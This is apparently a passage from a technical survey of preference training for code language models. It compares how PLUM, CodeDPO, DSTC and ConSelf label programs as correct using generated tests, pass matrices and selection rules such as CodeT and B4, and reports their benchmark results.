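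In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) later audited similar tests. They had DeepSeek-V3 write both solutions and tests, then asked programmers to review 200 Python samples that had passed and 100 that had failed. The reviewers judged only 21% of the test suites correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the programs that failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Agreement between the model's tests and the experts' tests was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.07 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.77 between junior and senior experts' tests. The model wrote its tests from a simple prompt that contained only the task description, so these results don't measure PLUM's error rate directly. But if close to half of PLUM's rejected programs were correct, many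 of its pairs would contain two correct programs.

### Which tasks the discarding removes

The consistency check tends to remove instructions that GPT-4 finds hard or unclear, which fits the low survival rate on Evol-Instruct. The last step removes tasks that the learner cannot solve. Zhang and colleagues did this to keep the trained model from drifting too far from the original. However, it also removes some tasks that the learner solves only occasionally. If a model solves a task one time in 20, it has a 36% chance of writing no correct program in 20 attempts. If it solves the task one time in 100, the chance is 82%. With 50 attempts, these figures fall to 8% and 61%.

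Some tasks that the learner cannot solve at all will stay in the data because a wrong program passes their tests. If each wrong program independently had a 5% chance of passing a task's few tests, at least one of 20 would pass 64% of the time. A wrong program would then be the chosen answer, and every pair built from the task would be tied because both programs are wrong. Drawing more samples per task keeps more of the hard tasks, but it also lets in more false passes.

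Losing hard tasks from the training data can weaken the trained model. In SFT experiments on a seven-billion-parameter model, Gureja and colleagues required programs to pass one, two, three or four generated tests. Adding the second test raised the trained model's average score by 3 points, but further tests lowered it, and stricter filtering removed hard problems disproportionately. In another experiment, they varied the mix of problems and accepted programs that passed 60% of their tests. Training data with 40% hard and 20% easy problems beat the reverse mix by 6 points. Thresholds of 60% to 80% generally worked better than requiring programs to pass every test, although with weak tests a lower threshold hurt slightly.

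A looser threshold is riskier for preference pairs than for SFT. An almost correct program is a reasonable example for SFT to imitate, but in a preference pair, the rejected program may be just as close to correct, or closer.

### How much the learners gained

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on about 1,000 OSS-Instruct tasks. Each figure below is the mean of the pass@1 scores on HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+.

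| Model | Before PLUM | With DPO | With KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen-1.5-Chat | 76.8 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 71.8 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| Magicoder-DS | 66.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Magicoder-S-DS | 71.9 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-DS | 71.8 | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-CL | 64.9 | 64.7 | 65.9 |

KTO's average score was higher than DPO's on five of the six models. This count includes a correction for DeepSeek-Coder with DPO, whose four scores (76.4, 65.9, 80.5 and 76.8) average 74.9. The paper prints 77.4, which would put DPO ahead of KTO on that model. The results don't settle which loss is better, because the KTO models were trained on all the labelled programs and the DPO models on a subsample.

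Both variants also beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning on all six models. The four Magicoder and OpenCodeInterpreter models had already seen these instructions during SFT, so their gains are unlikely to come from new tasks.

PLUM also improved models that had not gone through SFT. With KTO, the average score of the StarCoder2 base model rose from 41.3 to 48.9 (the paper misprints the second figure as 62.2), and CodeQwen's base model rose from 57.5 to 67.7. Gains were uneven on the harder LiveCodeBench. Magicoder-DS rose from 14.0% to 25.8%, while OpenCodeInterpreter-DS rose from 21.9% to 22.3% and got worse on the easy problems.

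The low survival rate on Evol-Instruct did little harm. DeepSeek-Coder averaged 76.0 after KTO on about 400 Evol-Instruct tasks, compared with 76.2 after training on OSS-Instruct and 74.6 after training on ShareGPT.

The gains vanished when the team used contest problems from CodeContests, with their existing tests, instead of tests written by GPT-4. Magicoder-S-DS stayed at 71.9 with KTO and reached 72.0 with DPO, and Magicoder-DS ended at 66.0 with either. The team attributes this to the difficulty of contest problems, whose intricate edge cases may distract a model from more basic skills. Faulty labels are at least as plausible a cause, since the CodeContests tests often mislabel programs, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

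### Whose mistakes are worth learning from

PLUM's best-known experiment changes only the source of the programs. PLUM repeats KTO training with programs from four other models, two smaller than the learners and two larger. A further run keeps the learner's own passing programs and uses copies of them with planted bugs as the rejected programs. The table shows averages of the same four scores as before.

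| Source of the programs | CodeQwen | DeepSeek-Coder | Magicoder-DS | Magicoder-S-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 76.8 | 71.8 | 66.1 | 71.9 |
| The learner itself (on-policy) | 79.3 | 76.2 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 78.4 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 78.1 | 75.2 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| Codestral-22B | 77.3 | 74.6 | 68.3 | 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 79.0 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 73.8 |
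| Own programs with planted bugs as rejected answers | 73.9 | 69.4 | 61.2 | 71.6 |

On-policy data gave the best average score for all four learners, but for three of them it beat the next-best source by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. A single HumanEval task that counts in both versions of the benchmark changes the average by 0.3 points. On-policy data had a clear lead only for Magicoder-DS, where the margin was 2.3 points. All the off-policy sources still gave better results than no preference training.

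The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was a worse source than the 1.3-billion-parameter one for three of the four learners. A stronger model writes more correct programs, but its failures may differ from those of a smaller learner, which would make them less useful as rejected answers.

*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found a larger on-policy advantage with DPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. It measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers after correcting for length (the length-controlled win rate). With on-policy data, this rate was 7.0 points higher in coding and 5.7 points higher in mathematics, but about 3 points lower in both creative writing and personal recommendations.

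Training on planted bugs lowered the scores of all four models. CodeQwen fell to 73.9, compared with 79.3 when trained on its own failed programs, and Magicoder-DS fell almost 5 points below its starting score. A script made the bugs by parsing a passing program into a syntax tree and altering parts of it at random. It could swap a function's arguments, change an operator, negate a condition, shift a loop's range by one, delete error handling or alter a return value.

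The published script checks only that the altered program is valid Python. It does not rerun the tests, and some edits are harmless, such as swapping the arguments in `max(a, b)`, so a correct program can enter the data as a rejected answer. Even when the bug is real, the learner may have been unlikely to write it. The rejected program also shares nearly every line with the chosen one, so training that makes it less probable can make those shared lines less probable too. The experiment doesn't show which of these problems caused the harm, and its result may not hold for datasets that check their planted bugs.

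Code that does not run also makes poor rejected answers. Keeping the same chosen programs but rejecting only programs that failed to run usually gave worse results than PLUM, and sometimes worse results than no preference training. Such pairs mostly teach a model to avoid crashes, but code that runs can still use the wrong algorithm. For a related reason, Zeng and colleagues later left out programs that passed no tests. Many of these had failed only because of a small syntax error or a missing software package.

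### Repeated rounds

To keep its data on-policy as the learner changes, PLUM can split the instructions into batches. The learner trains on one batch, then writes the programs for the next. The total number of instructions stays the same, and the existing tests label the new programs without a reward model.

The team tried this on problems from LeetCode, a website for practising job-interview questions. The reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of solved problems out of 180:

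| Model | Before PLUM | DPO, one round | DPO, repeated | KTO, one round | KTO, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen-1.5-Chat | 61 | 66 | 67 | 64 | 67 |
| Magicoder-DS | 35 | 40 | 42 | 41 | 41 |

Repeating the process added between zero and three solved problems. Most of the improvement came from the first round, and the later gain is too small to show that fresh data helped.

Other evidence for repeated rounds is stronger, although it doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data. *CodeLutra* (Tao et al., 2025) repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on its own successes and failures. With 500 samples from a data-science task, its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 48.6%.

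### What later pipelines kept and changed

Later work still contrasts passing programs with failing ones. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, builds each DPO pair from one passing and one failing program in a shared pool, and uses the unpaired programs for KTO. Most changes since PLUM concern the tests.

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the tests and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to write the solution that filtered them. A second model is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. When a test failed, the researchers dropped only that test, not the whole response.

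One experiment compared reward models trained with and without the filter, using each to pick the best of 16 programs. Filtering raised the average score from 45.2% to 47.7% when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the programs, and from 56.6% to 57.6% when Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did. On HumanEval, however, filtering lowered the score for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs from 91.5% to 90.2%.

*KodCode* (2025), a dataset for training code models, used GPT-4o to write both the solutions and the tests, but allowed more attempts on hard problems. *SecPI* (2026) puts the limit at ten attempts per problem. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, ten attempts raise the chance of keeping the problem to 65%. They also make it more likely that a solution will pass faulty tests because it has the same fault. According to Zhu and colleagues, KodCode's tests must also exercise every branch of the solution. That prevents tests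 from skipping part of the code, but it can't reveal a case for which the solution has no branch.

Voting among solutions is another way to label test outputs. For *rStar-Coder* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote 16 solutions per problem, and the pipeline accepted their outputs as correct if a majority agreed on every test input. The argument is that wrong programs tend to fail in different ways. This argument is weaker when one model misreads a problem the same way each time, so *X-Coder* (2026) takes votes from several models. It reports 94.7% labelling accuracy on the TACO dataset.

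Voting has the same weakness on hard cases as PLUM's check. Zhu and colleagues point out that agreement is least likely on difficult tests, so voting discards many of them. Using tests from several models does not always help either. When Gureja and colleagues used tests from three models instead of one, scores rose by 3 points in C++ and 1 in Java but fell by 1 in Python.

Better prompts for the test writer improved the results further. Showing it a candidate solution and some initial tests, and asking it to cover what those tests missed, raised the trained model's average by 3 points. Showing it several solutions and asking for tests that at least one would fail added another point.

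All these methods depend on a capable test writer. Gureja and colleagues call the resulting limit a verification ceiling, since programs that the test writer cannot recognise as correct never reach the learner as good examples. This limit matters most to a developer training the strongest model available, who has no stronger model to write the tests. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025) has the learner write its own problems, programs and tests. This removes the need for a teacher but makes false passes more likely, because a learner that misunderstands a task can make the same mistake in the program and in the tests that label it.

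## Ranking programs and tests against each other (CodeDPO)

PLUM accepts a set of tests once a single solution has passed it. CodeDPO keeps all the generated tests, including wrong ones, and uses the test results to estimate how far to trust each test. Zhang and colleagues, a different team from PLUM's, start from a pass matrix, a table of which sampled programs pass which generated tests. Here is a small one:

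| Program | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 (a wrong test) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
| c2 | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| c3 | pass | fail | fail | pass | 2 |
| c4 | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 |

A developer sees only the passes and failures and doesn't know that t4 is wrong. No program passes every test, so PLUM would discard this task. Counting passed tests puts c1 first but ties c2 with c3, although c2 passes two valid tests and c3 passes only one.

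### Choosing by agreement: CodeT and B4

Researchers used pass matrices to pick one answer from many before anyone used them to make preference pairs. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has the same model write up to 100 programs and 500 tests for each HumanEval problem. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, scores each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass, and picks any program from the top group. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, this raised the share of problems solved from 47.0% to 65.8%. *Consistency Meets Verification*, a 2026 paper, uses the same kind of agreement to discard invalid tests.

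Like the voting methods described earlier, CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely agree by chance. In the matrix above, each program is in its own group, so CodeT gives c1 a score of 3 and c2 and c3 a score of 2 each, leaving those two tied as simple counting does.

*B4* (Chen, Hong et al., 2024) derives the best choice under a simple model of the pass matrix. In this model, all correct programs pass the same tests, which are called valid. A wrong program passes each valid test with one unknown probability and each invalid test with another, and all these outcomes are independent.

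B4 takes each of CodeT's groups in turn. It supposes that the programs in the group are correct, the tests they pass are valid, and everything else is wrong. It then scores how well this explains the matrix:

B4 score = B(n₁ + 1, m₁ − n₁ + 1) · B(n₀ + 1, m₀ − n₀ + r) · B(p + s, N − p + 1) · B(q + s, M − q + 1)

The group contains p of the N programs, which pass q of the M tests. The programs outside the group pass n₁ of their m₁ runs on those q tests and n₀ of their m₀ runs on the remaining tests. The Beta function B(a, b), the integral of u^(a−1)·(1 − u)^(b−1) over u from 0 to 1, averages over an unknown probability u. A larger r favours explanations in which wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, and a larger s favours larger groups.

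The B4 paper's example is a function that returns the sum of two numbers. Tests 1, 2 and 3 are correct, and tests 4 and 5 are wrong. Two correct programs pass tests 1, 2 and 3. One wrong program passes tests 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another passes tests 3 and 4. Ranking by the number of tests passed puts the first wrong program on top, with four. CodeT multiplies the number of programs that pass the same tests by the number of those tests, which gives the correct pair 2 × 3 = 6 and the wrong programs 4 and 2. With r = s = 10, B4 gives the correct pair 1.20 × 10⁻¹², about ten times the score of the next group.

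The same model predicts when the simpler rules fail. Counting passed tests becomes reliable as the number of valid tests grows. But if the tests stay the same and the number of wrong programs grows, one of them will eventually, by luck, pass as many tests as the correct programs. CodeT improves with more programs if a large enough share of them are correct; otherwise it gets worse. B4 helped most on hard tasks. On the hardest contest problems, where some but fewer than half of the programs were correct, two of B4's three settings picked a correct one 24.0% of the time, compared with 16.0% for CodeT and 7.0% for a random choice.

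B4's score is an approximation because it treats every program in a group as correct at once. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) calculated each program's exact probability of being correct under the same model. At the default settings, using the exact probabilities changed none of the choices in 2,421 comparisons on one set of matrices or 4,035 on another. Any further improvement would have to come from better assumptions or better tests.

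Simple counting has also become more competitive with newer models. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) had models write ten programs and ten test suites per task. On quantum-programming tasks, picking the program with the highest average share of tests passed raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 42.0% to 54.1%, compared with 51.3% for CodeT. This method also beat B4.

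### How CodeDPO scores programs and tests

CodeDPO starts with about 100,000 functions from open-source code. A language model lists the programming concepts in each function and writes a new task from them. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 then writes 15 programs and 15 tests for each task, using a high temperature (1.5) for variety. Every program runs on every test.

Each program and test starts with a score of 1. In every round, both sets of scores change:

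new score of program c = (1 − d) × old score of c + d × (sum of the old scores of the tests that c passes)

new score of test t = (1 − d) × old score of t + d × (sum of the old scores of the programs that pass t)

The number d, between 0 and 1, sets how much of a score comes from the latest round of test results. CodeDPO uses d = 0.85 and ten rounds. The idea comes from PageRank, Google's early method for ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more. PageRank divides a page's score among the pages it links to, but a test in CodeDPO gives its full score to every program that passes it. As a result, CodeDPO's scores usually keep growing, and only their proportions settle.

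With d = 0.5, the small matrix works out as follows:

1. After one round, c1 has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Both c2 and c3 have 1.5, and c4 has 0.5. Among the tests, t1 has 2, t2 has 1.5, and t3 and t4 have 1 each.
2. In the second round, c1 gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (2 + 1.5 + 1) = 3.25. For c2 the sum is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (2 + 1.5) = 2.5, and for c3 it is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 2.25. c4 falls to 0.25.

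The second round breaks the tie in favour of c2, because two programs pass t2 and only one passes t4. With more rounds, the scores of c1, c2 and c3 approach a ratio of about 100 : 81 : 57.

The example in the CodeDPO paper doesn't follow the printed formulas. It has three programs and three tests: the first program passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes test 1, and the third passes test 3. According to the paper, the first program's score rises from 1 to 1.75 and then 2.6875, but the formulas give 1.5 and then 2. The scores differ because the code in the paper's appendix updates the tests first and uses their new scores to update the programs within the same round. Both versions give the same order for the small matrix above.

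Each task supplies one pair, a high-ranked and a low-ranked program. Zhang and colleagues drop pairs whose scores are too close, leaving about 93,000 correctness pairs. This also removes many tasks with useless tests. A test that every program passes adds the same amount to each score in a given round, so if all of a task's tests are like that, its programs end up with equal scores.

### Whether better rankings make better models

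To check the scores, Zhang and colleagues sampled 15 programs and tests for each HumanEval problem and compared several rankings of the programs with the results of the benchmark's own tests. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.86 for CodeDPO's scores, 0.77 for counting passed tests and 0.61 for separating programs that passed every test from the rest. With only five programs and tests per problem, the correlation for CodeDPO's scores fell to 0.74, while using 50 instead of 15 made almost no difference. The correlation may be lower on tasks harder than HumanEval's.

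The team also trained models on pairs chosen in different ways. The table shows the mean score, in percent, across HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+. A dash marks a combination without a reported result.

| How the pairs were chosen | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Phi-2 | Magicoder-S-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 41.5 | 53.7 | 71.2 |
| At random | 31.7 | 30.8 | – |
| Programs that passed every test against the rest | 42.7 | 55.5 | 72.4 |
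| Most against fewest passed tests | 44.3 | 55.5 | 74.3 |
| CodeT's score | – | – | 73.6 |
| CodeDPO's score | 48.7 | 58.8 | 77.8 |

CodeDPO's pairs gave the highest average score for all three models, 3.3 to 4.4 points above the next-best rule. Part of that lead may come from its pairs for speed, since the CodeDPO scores are from models trained on the full dataset, which includes those pairs. CodeT's rule was also at a disadvantage because it needs many programs to form groups and had only 15.

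Training on random pairs lowered the smallest model's HumanEval score from 31.5% to 21.3%, and Phi-2's from 48.8% to 22.6%. The random labels therefore did not simply cancel out, which would have left the scores about the same. One likely reason is the SFT term in CodeDPO's loss, which trains the model to imitate the chosen program even when that program is wrong.

More data helped up to a point. The smallest model scored 32.9% on HumanEval with a quarter of the data, 36.6% with half, 41.5% with three quarters and 42.1% with all of it. The last quarter added one solved problem. With only a quarter of the data, the model's MBPP score fell from 57.4% before training to 55.1%.

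CodeDPO did not clearly beat PLUM, which used about 1,000 tasks. Averaged over the same four benchmarks, CodeDPO scored higher for three of the five models that both teams trained, and PLUM scored higher for the other two (Magicoder-DS and the StarCoder2 base model). PLUM used tests written by GPT-4 and programs written by the model being trained, so the comparison doesn't show which labelling rule is better. CodeDPO's gains were also small on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science tasks. Magicoder-S-DS rose from 42.9% to 43.7% overall, but fell about seven points on both the PyTorch tasks and the TensorFlow tasks.

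### When wrong programs and wrong tests agree

CodeDPO assumes that a test is more reliable when more programs pass it. Like voting, this fails when a model repeatedly misreads the problem in the same way. Suppose the small matrix had two more programs with c3's mistake, so that three of the six programs passed t1 and t4. Counting passes would still rank c1 first, as would two rounds of CodeDPO's formulas at d = 0.5, with scores of 3.75 to 3.25. But with CodeDPO's own settings of ten rounds and d = 0.85, the three wrong programs score about 2% higher than c1. A pair containing c1 and one of these programs would therefore mark the wrong program as better, although CodeDPO might drop the pair because the scores are close. CodeT also picks the wrong group here, as does B4 with r = s = 10.

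CodeDPO's formulas also fail on B4's example of adding two numbers. The wrong program that passes four tests ranks above the two correct ones in every round, whatever the value of d. CodeT gets this case right because it rewards programs for behaving identically, whereas CodeDPO gives a large advantage to a program that passes more tests.

A model sometimes misreads a problem the same way in both its programs and its tests. In experiments with code-cushman-001, another OpenAI model, CodeT failed to rank a correct program first on 53 of HumanEval's 164 problems, even though the model had written one. *CodeT* attributes about 20% of these failures to issues such as ambiguous descriptions, missed edge cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the task. In one problem, the order in which a list must be sorted depends on the sum of its first and last values.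 Four programs that wrongly added up the whole list outranked three that added only those two values. *B4* also acknowledges that a shared misreading makes wrong programs more likely to pass wrong tests.

Like voting, CodeDPO undervalues valid tests that few programs pass, even without a shared misreading. In the small matrix, only t3 separates c1 from c2. After two rounds at d = 0.5, t3 scores 1.5, while the wrong test t4 scores 1.25 and t1, which three programs pass, scores 3.5. If one more program shared c3's mistake, t4 would outscore t3.

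Menet and colleagues examined 261,566 tests written by Qwen3-235B and found two main clusters, one of tests that most programs pass and one of tests that most programs fail. A test that most programs fail may check a difficult edge case or may be wrong, and the number of programs that pass it is not enough to tell which. CodeDPO is therefore likely to work worst on hard tasks, where correct programs are in the minority.

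### Pairs for speed

Zhang and colleagues also made about 21,000 pairs in which the chosen program is faster. For each task, they took the top-ranked program and treated the tests it passed as reliable. They then timed all the programs on those tests and paired a fast program with a slow one.

After the models were trained on both kinds of pairs, their programs ran 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast as before, measured on problems that the model solved both before and after training. Between 20% and 45% of the programs became at least 10% faster. The average running time of Phi-2's programs on HumanEval+ fell from 0.250 to 0.172 seconds. Such short times are noisy, so CodeDPO repeated each evaluation five times. On EffiBench, a benchmark for efficient code, training Magicoder-S-DS cut its programs' total running time by 28% and peak memory use by 5%.

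The speed pairs depend on the correctness ranking. If the top-ranked program is wrong, some of the tests used for timing may be wrong too. The published algorithm assigns the maximum time to any program that fails one of these tests, so a fast, correct program could enter the data as the slow one. Even with valid tests, the "slow" program in a pair may be incorrect, and the pair then trains the model more for correctness than for speed. The results compare models before and after all of the training, so they don't show how much the speed pairs contributed.

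### Whether CodeDPO needs a stronger model

The CodeDPO dataset cost only about $80 and was made without GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues present the method as a way to make preference data without such powerful models, but DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which wrote the programs, was much stronger than the models they trained, which had between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. Much of the benefit may have come from imitating its programs. SFT on the chosen programs alone raised the smallest model's HumanEval score by 7.5 points, compared with 10.5 points for CodeDPO.

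CodeDPO removes the need for a second, more reliable model to write the tests. But a developer with no stronger model would have to take both the programs and the tests from the model being trained, and CodeT's results suggest that this would lower accuracy. When weaker models used tests from code-davinci-002 instead of their own, CodeT's score rose by 11.0 points on HumanEval for CodeGen, a 16-billion-parameter model, and by 15.9 points on MBPP for the smaller InCoder.

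Later work shows that a model can still improve this way. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on its own programs and tests. Rewarding only programs that passed every test lowered the model's average coding score from 34.7% to 32.9%. The score rose when *ZeroCoder* also trained the model to write better tests and rewarded the programs that a selection rule picked from the pass matrix. It reached 35.1% with counting, 36.3% with CodeT and up to 39.8% with B4.

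The fixed rules sometimes became less accurate during training, as the model's programs and tests changed. Fan and colleagues therefore used ten tasks with known answers to reset B4's two settings before each step, and also trained on those tasks, which brought the score to 42.2%. Most of that gain depended on rewarding tests that could catch planted bugs. Without that part of the reward, the score was 35.3%, barely above the model's starting score.

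## Using only the model's own code and tests (DSTC)

DSTC, short for "Direct Preference Learning with Only Self-Generated Tests and Code", builds its pairs using only programs and tests written by the model being trained, whereas CodeDPO took them from a model much stronger than the ones it trained. Liu and colleagues tried DSTC mainly on StarCoder2-15B-Instruct, an open model with 15 billion parameters. StarCoder2 had written the roughly 50,000 instructions they used, and the model had already been trained on them with SFT, so preference training added no new tasks.

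For each instruction, the model writes several responses, each with reasoning, a program, an explanation and tests. DSTC then runs every program on every response's tests and records the results in a pass matrix. A test from one response can run a program from another only if both use the same function name, so Liu and colleagues put the name in the prompt and removed it before training. DSTC treats all the tests in one response as a single test, so one wrong expected output makes the whole set wrong.

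### The four selection rules

DSTC picks two programs and two tests from the matrix:

1. The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests.
2. The chosen test is the hardest one that this program passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass.
3. The rejected test is the easiest one that at least one program fails.
4. The rejected program is the one that passes the fewest tests among those that fail the rejected test.

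In the small matrix from the CodeDPO example, c1 passes three tests, more than any other program. The hardest of the three is t3, which only c1 passes. The easiest test that any program fails is t1, which only c4 fails. The chosen response is therefore c1 with t3, and the rejected response is c4 with t1. The wrong test, t4, is not used in the pair.

The result stays the same if two more programs share c3's mistake, where CodeDPO's own settings ranked the wrong programs above c1. DSTC counts each test once, so agreement among wrong programs does not feed back into the scores. But DSTC fails on B4's example of adding two numbers. It chooses the wrong program that passes four tests, and the hardest test that program passes, test 5, is also wrong. It rejects the other wrong program, so the pair is tied and leaves out both correct programs. The second rule carries this risk in general because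 it favours tests that few programs pass.

Unlike PLUM, DSTC does not require the chosen program to pass every test, so it can use tasks that PLUM would discard. However, a chosen program may have passed only one test out of many. If every program passes every test, no test qualifies as the rejected one, so there is no pair for DPO to train on. KTO can still use the chosen answer alone.

### Why program and test form one answer

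DSTC trains on each program joined to its selected test, with a sentence between them stating that the code should satisfy the assertions that follow. In the example, the chosen answer is c1 followed by t3, and the rejected answer is c4 followed by t1.

A label on the joined answer records a test result, while a label on the code alone would be a guess about correctness. The chosen code passed its test and the rejected code failed its test, and both statements hold even if a test is wrong.

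The probability of a joined answer splits into two parts:

log π(c, t | x) = log π(c | x) + log π(t | c, x)

The first part is the probability of the program, and the second is the probability of the test given the program. DPO can lower its loss by changing either. If it changes the second, the model may learn which tests a given program passes, which may help it reason about code. But it could also learn only that hard-looking tests belong in good answers, since the chosen test is always hard and the rejected test is always easy. The benchmarks measure neither lesson, because they require only the program.

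Joining each program to a test also helps in an odd case that the published algorithm allows, where the same program is both chosen and rejected. This can happen when a correct program passes the most tests but is the only one to fail a wrong test. If that test is the easiest one that any program fails, the program is also selected as the rejected one. Without the tests, the pair would be two identical programs and give DPO no training signal. With the tests joined on, the program's own probability cancels out and DPO trains only the choice of test.

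But training can promote bad code even when the execution result is accurate. In B4's example, the chosen answer is a wrong program with a wrong test that it passes, and training makes both more probable.

### How good the pairs are

To check the pairs, Liu and colleagues had the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-V2 write new tests for the selected programs. The last three rows of the table follow from the first three by subtraction.

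| Share of pairs, in percent | Without DSTC | With DSTC |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen program passes | 45.1 | 51.9 |
| Rejected program passes | 23.1 | 16.7 |
| Rightly ordered (chosen passes, rejected fails) | 26.2 | 36.9 |
| Tied, both pass | 18.9 | 15.0 |
| Reversed (chosen fails, rejected passes) | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Tied, both fail | 50.7 | 46.4 |

With DSTC, 51.9% of chosen programs and 16.7% of rejected programs pass. The chosen program passes and the rejected one fails in 36.9% of pairs, so both must pass in another 15.0%. That leaves 1.7% of pairs reversed, with the rejected program passing and the chosen one failing.

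These figures depend on what the 36.9% means, which Liu and colleagues define in two ways. In the table's caption, it is the share of correctly ordered pairs, but in the text it is the share in which both programs pass or both fail. Only the caption can be right. If that row of the table counted ties, 26.2% of the pairs without DSTC would be tied, and the pass rates would then require 47.9% to be correctly ordered. That is impossible, because the chosen program passes in only 45.1% of the pairs without DSTC.

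DSTC therefore raises the number of correctly ordered pairs per reversed pair from about six to about 22. It also widens the gap between the shares of correctly ordered and reversed pairs from 22.0 to 35.2 percentage points. This gap determines the average push towards correct code at the start of training.

However, ties fall only from 69.6% to 61.4%. No selection rule can produce a correctly ordered pair for a task on which every sampled program is wrong, and many of the 46.4% of pairs in which both programs fail probably come from such tasks. Other pairs in this group may include correct programs that failed because the larger model's tests were wrong, a problem Gureja and colleagues found with the later DeepSeek-V3. The table shows only how the programs did on a stronger model's tests, and nobody has measured how often those tests were wrong here.

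### Benchmark results

The next table gives pass@1 scores for StarCoder2-15B-Instruct. The columns headed "plain" come from preference training without DSTC.

| Benchmark | Before | Plain DPO | DPO with DSTC | Plain KTO | KTO with DSTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 72.0 | 70.1 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 62.2 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 54.3 | 66.5 |
| MBPP | 75.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
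| MBPP+ | 60.9 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| BigCodeBench complete, all tasks | 45.1 | 46.6 | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| BigCodeBench complete, hard tasks | 14.9 | 14.2 | 16.2 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| BigCodeBench instruct, all tasks | 37.6 | 38.1 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.9 |
| BigCodeBench instruct, hard tasks | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 8.1 | 14.2 |

With DSTC, all eight scores rose under both losses, by an average of 1.7 points with DPO and 1.8 with KTO. On HumanEval, the model solved four more problems after DPO with DSTC. Plain DPO gained only 0.3 points on average, although it beat DPO with DSTC on MBPP, MBPP+ and the full instruct version of BigCodeBench.

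DSTC has its clearest effect on KTO. Plain KTO lowered the model's HumanEval score from 72.0% to 62.8%, a loss of 15 problems, while KTO with DSTC raised it from 72.0% to 73.8%. Liu and colleagues do not explain the drop. One possible cause is that KTO treats each answer separately. When DPO compares two wrong programs that share most of their lines, much of the increase in one program's probability cancels against the decrease in the other's. KTO has no paired program to offset a wrong one marked good. The two losses also ran with different settings, including a β of 0.3 for KTO and 0.2 for DPO, so the comparison is rough.

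DSTC with DPO also helped a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct. Seven of its eight scores rose. HumanEval went from 77.4% to 79.9%, and the hard instruct tasks went from 14.9% to 18.2%, a gain of five tasks. The eighth score, on all the instruct tasks, fell from 42.0% to 41.0%. There is no plain DPO run on this model for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from DSTC's choice of pairs.

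Liu and colleagues removed DSTC's selection rules and its joining one at a time, and concluded that both are necessary. The scores support this for the selection rules but barely for the joining. Without the selection rules, seven of the eight scores were lower than with full DSTC, and the average gain over the original model fell from 1.7 points to 0.5. Without the joining, four scores were lower, three were higher and one was unchanged, and the average gain was 1.2 points. The largest drop without the selection rules was on HumanEval+, from 66.5% to 62.2%, and the largest without the joining was on HumanEval, from 74.4% to 72.0%.

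Most of these differences amount to a few tasks. Liu and colleagues report one training run per setting and score one answer per task, so a second run might reverse the smaller differences, such as the 0.5 points between DSTC with and without joining. The collapse of plain KTO is too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

### Leaving out tasks the model cannot judge

If ties come mostly from tasks that are too hard, leaving those tasks out should help. Zhang, Cheng and Hu (2026) tested this with DPO in *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus*, averaging three runs per setting. Their method, ConSelf, uses the test inputs supplied with about 20,000 problems but not the expected outputs.

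The model writes 15 programs per problem, and ConSelf groups those that give identical outputs on all the inputs. It then calculates the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of programs in group i. Ten programs in one group and five in another give H = 0.64. Fifteen programs that all disagree give 2.71. ConSelf rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and drops every problem above a limit of 0.3 or 0.55, depending on the model. If 2.71 is the highest value in the dataset, the first problem scores 0.24 and stays, and the second scores 1 and goes. ConSelf also drops problems on which all the programs agree, because they offer no contrast.

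For each remaining problem, ConSelf uses the program whose outputs most often match those of the others as the chosen program, and up to three programs with less agreement as the rejected ones. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the chosen program's level of agreement, so doubtful pairs affect training less.

| Average of five pass@1 scores | Before | DPO on all problems | ConSelf |
|---|---|---|---|
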